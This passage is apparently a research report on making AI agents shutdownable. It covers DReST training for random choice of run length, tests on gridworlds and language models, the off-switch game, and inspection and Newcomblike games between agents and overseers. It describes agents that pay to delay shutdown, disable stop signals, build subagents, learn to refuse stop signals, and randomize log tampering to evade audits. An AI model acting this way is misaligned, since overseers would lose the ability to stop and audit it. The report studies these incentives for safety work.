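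*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) leaves exploration to trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs. At step $t$, the agent hands control to a mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$ (1% at step one million), and the mentor's turns get longer over time. The agent also hands over control whenever its forecast of future reward falls too low. It assigns some probability to anything unprecedented bringing a large loss $L$, although real rewards are never negative.

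If $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the agent's own optimizing policy provably will never be the first to trigger an event that a program of length $K$ bits can recognize. If such a program can recognize that the stop mechanism is broken, and no mentor ever breaks it, the agent won't either. The result covers stochastic environments, unlike Orseau and Armstrong's result for their idealized agent. Mentors need to know a safe action, but don't have to recognize every dangerous one. However, each extra bit in the program doubles the required $L$, and a larger $L$ makes the agent hand over control more readily. The agent is also uncomputable, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

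Holtman concludes that no technique can provably eliminate the risk from unsafe exploration. He recommends several independent safety mechanisms, so that one random action is unlikely to disable them all.

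## Training an agent to randomize over how long it runs

The designs discussed so far mostly tolerate or limit an agent's random choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes training an agent to pick randomly between an early and a late shutdown when it can freely choose either. He hopes that such an agent won't go to any trouble to change when people shut it down.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

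The proposal responds to a theorem Thornley published in 2024 about an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with a certain probability. The agent can raise or lower that probability, and its choice affects nothing else. Suppose the agent values the future at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 4 if somebody does.

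| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 |

This agent prevents the press. If the values were swapped, it would cause one.

The theorem gives the same result without using numerical values. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind it. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and is indifferent to shifts of probability between equally good outcomes. It predicts its own next choice when it plans, and it cares only about the results of manipulating the button. If such an agent prefers either the pressed or the unpressed outcome to the other, it reliably causes or prevents the press accordingly. Thornley's companion theorems suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference,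 and that more patient agents will give up more now to influence the button later.

Thorstad replies that a shutdown request is information. If a person asks an agent to stop, continuing is probably more harmful than the agent thought, so the agent may now prefer shutdown. An agent that respects people's wishes will also object to tampering with the shutdown button after a request. Both replies work only if the agent gives some weight to what people want, but Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for agents whose goals have gone wrong.

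### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

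In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) define preference by behavior. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it would always choose $X$ when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They argue that this matches how we judge people, since we wouldn't say that someone who picks $X$ 60% of the time prefers it. The definition also concerns the agent's behavior, which is what matters for safety.

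The definition is strict because any variation in an agent's choices counts as a lack of preference. A softmax policy at temperature 1 picks an action worth 10 over one worth 9 about 73% of the time, yet it counts as having no preference between them. The experiments therefore measure how random the choices are, not just whether they vary.

Lacking a preference in this sense is different from ranking two options equally. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a short run that scores 5 and a long run that scores 7. If it ranked them equally, raising the long run's score to 9 would make it choose the long run. An agent that satisfies POST prefers a long run that scores 9 to one that scores 7, but it still chooses at random between the long run that scores 9 and the short run. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, and no single utility scale can represent them.

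### A reward that pays less for repetition

Thornley and colleagues train this pattern with a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length. If it collects a coin of value $c$ in run $i$, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,N_i(\ell)-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

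where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $N_i(\ell)$ is how many earlier runs in the series had the length $\ell$ that the agent has now chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The fraction $c/m$ makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have done so under an even split.

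The table shows the rewards in the first four runs when there are two lengths, $\lambda=0.9$, and the agent always collects the most it can.

| Choices | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 3.70 |
| Long, short, long, short | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 1.054 | 4.11 |
| Fair coin each time (average) | 1 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 4.01 |

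Alternating between lengths gives the agent the most reward, but it can't do so deliberately because the designers prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It repeatedly faces the same decision without knowing that it has faced it before, like the driver in the absent-minded driver problem. A deterministic policy therefore chooses the same length every time, so a stochastic policy can do strictly better.

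With two runs, let $p$ be the probability of choosing the long run. The agent repeats itself with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and the expected total is

$$1+\lambda^{-1/2}\Big[1-(1-\lambda)\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)\Big].$$

This is largest when repetition is least likely, at $p=1/2$.

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that for any series of more than one run, a policy with the highest expected return must spread its choices as evenly as possible over the lengths and collect the most it can at each. With the formula above, this fails for some long series. The expected reward in run $i$ is

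$$\lambda^{-\frac{i-1}{2}}\Big[p\big(1-(1-\lambda)p\big)^{i-1}+(1-p)\big(1-(1-\lambda)(1-p)\big)^{i-1}\Big].$$

For $\lambda=0.9$ and 32 runs, the even split gives the highest total reward, 32.7, compared with 15.9 for always choosing the same length. For 64 runs, the even split gives 66.9, but a split of about 32 to 68 gives 67.6. Late in a long series, the reward for the less-used length is so high that choosing it occasionally more than makes up for the low reward for the other.

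The difference is only about 1%, and it may not matter in training. If the training method credits each choice only with the reward from its own run, training pushes the agent toward an even split however long the series is, because the rarer length always earns more reward on average.

### Measuring usefulness and neutrality

Two measures correspond to the two parts of POST. Let $C$ be the value of the coins collected, discounted for delay, and $L$ the length of the run. The Usefulness of a policy $\pi$ is the expected share of the available coins that it collects:

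$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{\ell}P_\pi(L=\ell)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C\mid L=\ell]}{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C\mid L=\ell]}.$$

"Available" means available in a run of the length the agent chose. An agent that always takes the short run and collects everything it can there scores 1, even if a longer run would have brought far more. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

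$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{\ell}P_\pi(L=\ell)\log_2P_\pi(L=\ell).$$

With two possible lengths, Neutrality ranges from 0, when the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, when it chooses each length half the time. The score falls slowly at first as the agent moves away from an even split, so an agent that chooses one length 79% of the time still scores about 0.74.

### Experiments in gridworlds

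In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that adds four more. The grid holds coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best available coin is the 2 in a four-step run and the 3 in an eight-step run.

They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value. All used a simple policy-gradient method, with 2,048 series of 64 runs each. Standard value-based methods such as Q-learning can't learn the required policy because they settle on the highest-valued action. The ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time and take the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. Both groups came close to the maximum Usefulness at about the same speed.

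The reward formula requires $m$, the best possible result for each length, which nobody will know exactly for a complicated task. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With $\lambda=0.9$, Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for coin values from 0.1 to 10. Rough estimates of $m$ may therefore be enough to keep the choice random, though an agent with a Neutrality of 0.5 can still pick one length 89% of the time.

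Each of these agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs that didn't appear in training, even in rotated or mirrored form. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with $\lambda=0.9$, series of 32 runs and 100 million steps of training. The table shows each method's test results, averaged over five training runs.

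| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The random choice of length carried over to new grids, but an average Neutrality of 0.75 doesn't show how even the choice was on each grid. The average could come from a 79–21 split on every grid, or from an even split on three-quarters of the grids and a fixed choice on the rest.

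The DReST agents' higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that randomness protected the DReST agents against overfitting. The Usefulness measure may also contribute, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the run length it chose, and a short run may be easier to play perfectly than a long one. Agents that chose short runs more often would then score higher without being more skilled.

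### From choosing at random to refusing to pay

An agent that chooses randomly between lengths isn't yet safe, since it might also choose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley and colleagues answer that the choice will be different outside training. A capable agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its actions leads to a lottery over lengths. For example, resisting might give it a 1% chance of shutdown at step 1 and a 99% chance at step 2, while allowing shutdown would reverse these probabilities, so both lengths are possible either way.

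They argue that a competent agent will always see its options like this. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet that loses a million dollars if that length occurs and pays nothing otherwise.

The papers also propose that, when choosing between such lotteries, the agent should never accept a worse result in order to shift probability from one length to another. They call both this condition and the measure "neutrality", so this report calls the condition "the no-payment condition". It applies when two options leave the same lengths possible. If one option gives a better result at some length and at least as good a result at every other, the agent must always choose it.

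*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, in its October 2026 update, gives an example in which an AI system is writing a legal brief:

| | Shutdown comes early | Shutdown comes late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% chance, scores 3 | 35% chance, scores 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend effort on delaying shutdown | 25% chance, scores 1 | 75% chance, scores 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score delays shutdown. The no-payment condition forbids this, because doing nothing gives the better brief whenever shutdown comes.

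Getting from POST to the no-payment condition requires a further principle, which Thornley and colleagues call "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Under this principle, an agent with no preference among several outcomes should prefer not to give anything up to change their odds. In their example, a customer gets a free ice cream and a wheel decides the flavor. A customer who doesn't prefer any flavor has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. In the legal example, the agent has no preference between the early brief that scores 3 and the late one that scores 9, so it shouldn't give up two points to make the late one more likely.

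Their main argument for the principle is that violating it wastes resources. Suppose half of an agent's decisions are free choices between a short and a long run, which it settles with a fair coin. The other half are like the legal example, and there it pays to raise the chance of a long run from 35% to 75%. Overall, its runs are long with probability

$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.75)=0.625.$$

The agent could get the same total by never paying and choosing the long run 90% of the time when the choice is free, since $\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.35)=0.625$. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove such unnecessary payments.

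This argument works only if the agent can sometimes strongly affect how long it runs without giving up reward. An agent that must always give up reward to do so can't make the exchange. Training must also reinforce the right behavior, whereas ordinary training would reward the agent in the legal example for its extra 0.4 points. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether an agent that chooses randomly in simple settings will refuse to give up reward to affect its length in others.

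### Tests on language models

The October update tested this on Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In training, the models read short descriptions of a task and chose when shutdown would come and how good the work would be. DReST rewarded them for varying the shutdown time while picking the better work. A comparison group received an ordinary reward proportional to the score. The researchers then gave the models 500 problems like the legal example, a kind that hadn't appeared in training. They also gave them 300 more in which paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

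| Model | Neutrality, ordinary → DReST | Pays to delay shutdown, ordinary → DReST | Pays when the gain is small, ordinary → DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87.0% → 67.7% | 70.9% → 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98.4% → 93.4% | 90.7% → 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86.1% → 66.2% | 75.7% → 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94.4% → 75.4% | 92.9% → 71.2% |

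With DReST, the models learned to choose lengths at random, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. All four models also paid less often, but they are still far from meeting the no-payment condition, which requires a rate of zero. On the main test, every model still paid in about two-thirds of its answers or more.

The effect could also come from models answering everything more randomly, which would move their rates toward 50%. The main results alone can't rule this out, because all the rates stay above 50%. However, two models fell below 50% on the problems with a small gain.

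The control questions provide better evidence. In one set, delaying shutdown lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, so there was no reason to delay. gpt-oss-20b still chose to delay 7.8% of the time after DReST, compared with 6.1% after ordinary training. If DReST had only raised the model's temperature enough to produce its fall from 94.4% to 75.4%, the model would have chosen to delay on these control questions roughly 25% of the time.

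A language model that always picks the first option is deterministic, but it looks perfectly random if experimenters vary the order of the options and pool the answers. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a Neutrality of almost 1 for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a fall in the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% and from 42% to 23%. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their results.

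They reran the experiments with larger models that reasoned before answering, and compared the models' answers when every prompt had the same order with their answers when the order varied. Estimates of Neutrality were at most 0.06 lower with a single order, so nearly all of the remaining randomness is genuine rather than an effect of the order.

### What the method costs

Thorstad argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a POST agent does its best at each run length but ignores the value of a longer run.

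His example is a grid in which runs last two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A POST agent presses it only part of the time, and its shortfall grows without limit as the designer adds coins that the agent can reach only in the longer run.

The loss is limited as a share of performance. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability and acts optimally for each gets the better result half the time, so it earns at least half of what the ordinary agent earns. With ten equally likely lengths, it is guaranteed only a tenth as much as the ordinary agent.

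Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness leaves this loss out, but reply that a deployed agent would rarely choose how long it runs by coin flip. They expect it to act like someone who can't influence when they will die but still makes good use of their time. They suggest using DReST in training environments where the agent can request more time or stop early. If operators decide how long a deployed agent runs, its willingness to stop early needn't cause this loss.

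The loss returns when an agent ought to use resources to keep running, for instance by recharging a battery or renewing the lease on a server. In the legal example, refusing to do so lowers the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1, or about 7%. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet measured the loss on realistic tasks. Thorstad argues more broadly that the loss is worth accepting only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters.

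### Small chances of surviving a shutdown command

Hudson, whose own method rewards accepting updates, objects that POST agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. The objection applies most clearly to a stronger condition, Neutrality+, in the first version of Cullen and colleagues' paper. There the agent adds up the value of an option at each possible length, without multiplying by the probabilities:

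$$\text{choose } X \text{ over } Y \text{ if } \sum_\ell u(X\mid\ell)>\sum_\ell u(Y\mid\ell).$$

Suppose people have ordered a shutdown that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can hand over its work, which is worth 8 if the shutdown succeeds and 0 if it fails, or prepare to carry on, which is worth 5 if the shutdown succeeds and 10 if it fails. The expected value is about 8 for handing over and about 5 for preparing to carry on. Adding the values without weighting them by probability instead gives 8 for handing over and 15 for preparing to carry on.

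Cullen and colleagues describe such an agent as taking the distribution over lengths as fixed, "though not necessarily uniform". A designer could therefore give unlikely lengths a small weight, and a weight of one in a million for survival would correct the example. But the agent will probably run for much longer if it hasn't received a shutdown command, and almost certainly won't if it has, so fixed weights that suit the first situation are badly wrong in the second.

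The October update uses the weaker no-payment condition, which doesn't determine the agent's choice here. Handing over is better if the shutdown succeeds and preparing is better if it fails, so neither option is at least as good as the other at every run length. The agent no longer has to prepare, but it still may. Neither condition requires the agent to obey with probability one.

### When delaying shutdown is free

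The no-payment condition has a similar gap when resistance doesn't lower the agent's result. In the stop-signal task, suppose the signal still gets through once in 1,000 runs after the agent takes the detour to disable it, so both routes leave the same run lengths possible. The agent must take the direct route if the detour lowers the result by 1 at each length. But if the detour leaves the results unchanged, the condition allows either route, and the agent may disable the signal by chance, as a utility-indifferent agent may.

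Thornley and colleagues close the gap by assuming that resisting shutdown always involves some loss. Resistance usually takes time or effort, and in theory any loss is enough, however small. But the condition doesn't forbid resistance that makes the result worse when shutdown comes early and better when it comes late. Designers therefore have to make sure that interference makes the result worse no matter when shutdown comes, much as Hudson requires for update channels.

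Another gap is that the agent might create other agents. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that a POST agent would build subagents if doing so improved its results however long it ran. The reply adds that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them, so people would probably notice, and that exact copies would share the agent's attitude to shutdown.

### Choices made in sequence

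If the agent makes several choices about how long it runs, rather than one, choosing randomly can leave it worse off than when it started. Suppose it is on course for a long run that scores 9, and someone offers it a short run that scores 5. It has no preference between the two, so it accepts with probability 1/2. If it accepts, someone then offers to exchange the short run for a long one that scores 7, which it also accepts with probability 1/2. One time in four, the agent ends up trading a 9 for a 7 of the same length, which it would never do directly.

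A natural remedy is to forbid the agent from accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the 9, it now refuses the 7 and keeps the short run every time. But under the behavioral definition, always choosing the short run over the long one is a preference for the short run. As the agent turns down more options, the rule could determine more and more of its choices, until it acts as though it cared about length. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) is part of a literature on how agents with incomplete preferences should make a series of choices.

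A biased choice isn't necessarily dangerous. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with a biased coin still has no reason to give anything up to bias it further, since it could have just chosen the option it wanted. That argument holds only if some randomness remains, and the rule above can remove all of it. The published experiments don't settle the matter, because each grid has one button, each language-model problem involves one decision, and DReST depends on the agent not remembering its earlier choices.

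## Deciding when a game calls for a randomized policy

By the averaging argument, an agent that acts alone and remembers everything has nothing to gain from randomizing, unlike an agent trained with DReST. But oversight involves at least two parties, and whether any of them gains from randomizing depends on what they want, what they remember and how well they can predict each other.

### A robot that can ask first

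*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human. Only the human knows $U_a$. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

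Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A rational human allows the action only if it is worth 10.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6 |

Waiting is the only best choice, so randomizing can only hurt. A robot that acts at once a tenth of the time expects 5.6. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

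$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\},$$

where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative with a rational human, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive to wait exists only because the human's decision carries information about the action's value. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would amount to a coin flip between acting and switching off. In the example, waiting would then be worth 1, which is less than acting at once.

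Now suppose the robot has become certain that the action is worth 10. Acting at once and waiting are both worth 10, because a rational human will allow the action, so the robot can always wait, never wait or flip a coin. If there is any chance that the human will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth less than 10 and the robot acts at once.

Human error matters less to an uncertain robot. Let the human make the wrong decision with probability $e$. In the first example, waiting is then worth

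$$0.6\cdot10\,(1-e)-0.4\cdot10\,e=6-10e,$$

which beats acting at once as long as $e$ is below 0.4. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good expects 9.8 from acting and $9.9-10e$ from waiting, so it waits only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Even with a perfect human, the difference is only 0.1, and a softmax policy at temperature 1 would bypass the human 47.5% of the time.

A more realistic human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a softmax choice, $\pi^H(U_a)=1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, in which a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If the robot's beliefs about $U_a$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

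$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU_a}\Big]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value. The second is the expected loss if the human's corrections, which overrule the robot's best guess, came at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human has limited rationality, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The human randomizes here, but the robot has no reason to, because one of its choices is strictly best except at exact thresholds such as $e=0.4$.

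All this assumes that the robot's model of human values is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a game in which a tenth of robots have a sign error in their reward function. Half of these robots ignore a shutdown instruction and cause a loss of 50. That lowers the average by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative value whatever the human does. Hard-coding a deterministic rule to shut down on instruction raises the value to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the situations where the rule applies.

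A designer could also tell the robot to defer whenever its options tie. According to the same paper, however, a robot kept exactly indifferent to shutdown would then defer whenever shutdown was an option, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### When the robot has private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their file deletion game, a human wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players receive the same payoff if the code runs:

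| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0. Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. The human sees only the row, so they refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The expected payoff is 1.

The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The code now runs in every case except the one that crashes the computer, for an expected payoff of

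$$\tfrac14(3-1+5)=\tfrac74.$$

Garber and colleagues show that this pair of policies is the only optimal one. So even a perfectly rational human who shares the assistant's goal does best with an assistant that sometimes bypasses them.

The best pair is also deterministic. The human can't see the type of code, so the assistant appears to them to skip the request at random half the time, but its choice depends on the code. If it flipped a coin instead, the expected payoff would be only 0.75.

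The averaging argument extends to any number of players with a common payoff. If the other players' policies are fixed, any player can replace a stochastic policy with a deterministic one that does at least as well. The switch can't hurt the others, because they all receive the same payoff. Starting from a best combination and doing this for each player in turn gives a deterministic combination that is also best. Garber and colleagues also prove that if only one deterministic combination is best, no stochastic combination is equally good.

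Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the assistant in the original game could tell the human the type of code, it could always wait, and the payoff would rise to 2 because the human would allow exactly the two good combinations. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one additional message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. In these games, the assistant still can't convey everything it knows, even with the additional message.

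A designer who values deference for its own sake must therefore accept a lower payoff. In the file deletion game, requiring the assistant to wait lowers the payoff by 3/4 per task. Nayebi's one-round guarantee, which builds on this kind of game, puts the most weight on waiting despite this loss.

### The absent-minded driver

A single agent can gain from randomizing if it can't tell whether it has already made a decision. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

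A deterministic plan must do the same thing at both exits. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25, and the best choice, $p=2/3$, gives 4/3. Tossing a coin before the trip to choose between the two deterministic plans doesn't help, because the average of their payoffs lies between 0 and 1.

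Piccione and Rubinstein prove that some deterministic policy is at least as good as any stochastic one unless the agent, like the driver, is absent-minded, so other kinds of forgetting don't make randomizing worthwhile. If the agent is absent-minded, there are always some payoffs for which randomizing is strictly better.

The same structure can occur in software. Suppose a monitoring program starts afresh at each of two checkpoints and can't tell them apart. Halting the job at the first checkpoint loses all the work, halting at the second saves it, and never halting leaves a partial result. With the driver's payoffs, the program does best by halting with probability 1/3 at each checkpoint, which gives an average payoff of 4/3. A counter that records the first checkpoint would let it always halt at the second and get a payoff of 4. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall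 Games* (2023) discusses why imperfect recall is relevant to AI agents, and mentions an AI driving assistant that takes over whenever the human driver makes a major error.

Piccione and Rubinstein also noticed a difficulty for an agent that reconsiders its plan along the way. Suppose the driver planned to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so at any exit he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he now chooses a new probability of continuing at this exit and any later one, the best choice is 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit earns only 1 on average, no more than he would with the best deterministic plan.

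The conflict disappears if the driver treats his behavior at the other exit as fixed and chooses only what to do now. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth $\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot4=2$, and if it is the second, 1. The two options then have the same expected value:

$$\text{continue: } 0.6\cdot2+0.4\cdot1=1.6,\qquad \text{exit: } 0.6\cdot0+0.4\cdot4=1.6.$$

Piccione and Rubinstein show that an optimal policy is always consistent in this sense. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) argues in reply that the planning and action stages involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. An agent with no memory may abandon a good stochastic policy if it replans as though it controlled all its future choices. Since the two options tie, always breaking ties the same way would also ruin the policy.

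### Inspection games

Randomizing can also pay when the parties have opposed interests. Suppose an overseer can inspect an agent's work at a cost of 1, and the agent can comply or break a rule. Breaking the rule gains the agent 2 if nobody inspects and costs it 8 if the overseer catches it. An undetected violation costs the overseer 10. Each cell gives the overseer's payoff first:

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
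|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −8 |
| Overseer doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

If the overseer always inspects, the agent complies, which makes inspection wasteful. If the overseer then stops inspecting, the agent stops complying, and inspection becomes worthwhile again. For every pair of deterministic policies, at least one side would gain by switching. Both sides therefore randomize in the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by departing alone.

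Each side's probability has to make the *other* side indifferent. If the agent violates with probability $q$ and the overseer inspects with probability $p$, then

$$-1=-10q\;\Rightarrow\; q=0.1,\qquad 0=2(1-p)-8p\;\Rightarrow\; p=0.2.$$

As a result, harsher penalties don't reduce violations in equilibrium. Raising the penalty from 8 to 18 halves the inspection rate to 10%, but the agent still violates 10% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to a game between an AI that solves problems and an auditor. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people facing higher penalties broke the rules less often than the equilibrium predicts. In theory, lowering the inspection cost to 0.1 does reduce the agent's violation rate, to 1%.

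The overseer can do better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. With a 21% inspection rate, the agent expects to lose 0.1 by violating, so it always complies, and the overseer loses an average of 0.21 instead of 1. The overseer's policy is stochastic and the agent's is deterministic. The overseer must keep inspecting at this rate even when the agent complies, for example by letting a program make the random draws.

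This result is weaker for a softmax agent. At temperature 1, it still violates 47.5% of the time when violating has an expected loss of 0.1. To reduce the violation rate to one in 1,000, the overseer would have to inspect 89% of the time, or keep inspecting 21% of the time and raise the penalty from 8 to about 40.

In theory, an overseer can inspect an exact maximizer as rarely as they like if the stakes rise in proportion. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves a similar result for payments. By inspecting less often and paying more for inspected work, an employer can bring its costs as close as it likes to what they would be if inspection were free. The paper calls such contracts impractical because the largest possible payment grows without limit while the chance of receiving anything goes to zero.

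von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, treats inspectors with a limited budget. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the other side can see when it has been there. An undetected violation gains the violator 1 at the inspector's expense, and a detected one loses it 1. Any fixed schedule fails completely, because the violator picks the other period. The best inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second, which reduces the expected loss from 1 to 1/3.

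In von Stengel's model, the best inspection probability depends on how many periods and inspections remain, but not on how many violations have gone undetected. An overseer can therefore follow this schedule without knowing what it has missed. If the inspector can commit to the schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* shows that when a player forgets, a game may have no equilibrium in policies that randomize separately at each decision, even with two players, directly opposed interests and two options per decision.

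### When others react to the policy itself

In an inspection game, the overseer chooses without knowing what the agent will do. Other overseers may have read the agent's code or sampled its behavior thousands of times, and they may respond to the probabilities they found. Bell and colleagues call an environment *Newcomblike* if rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about a predictor who fills a box with money only if it expects you to leave a second box behind.

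An overseer who predicts the agent can create the same problem. Suppose operators estimate the probability $p$ that an agent accepts stop signals, and give it a valuable task, worth 10, with probability $p$. Refusing a signal gains the agent an extra 5 whether or not it received the task. Then

$$\text{accept: }10p,\qquad\text{refuse: }10p+5,\qquad\text{policy average: }5+5p.$$

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, refusing looks better than accepting by 5 for any fixed policy. But the policy of always accepting earns 10, while always refusing earns 5.

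Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner, such as Q-learning, settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy takes is a best action given that the agent follows it. The result requires that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only its highest-rated actions. Here the only ratifiable policy is to refuse every signal. If the learner settles on a policy, it therefore learns to disobey, even though the operators meant to reward obedience and the learner would earn twice as much by obeying.

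If the learner stops trying some actions, the condition weakens so that only the actions it still takes must have equal value. Every deterministic policy satisfies this, including "always accept". An agent that stopped exploring refusals early enough could therefore remain obedient, while one that keeps exploring will learn that refusing has a higher value.

In other Newcomblike environments, the best policy has to be stochastic. Suppose an agent wants to tamper with one of two logs, and the overseer can audit only one. The overseer audits each log with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to choosing it. The agent gains 10 if it escapes the audit. If it picks the first log with probability $p$, it expects

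$$10\cdot2p(1-p)=20p(1-p).$$

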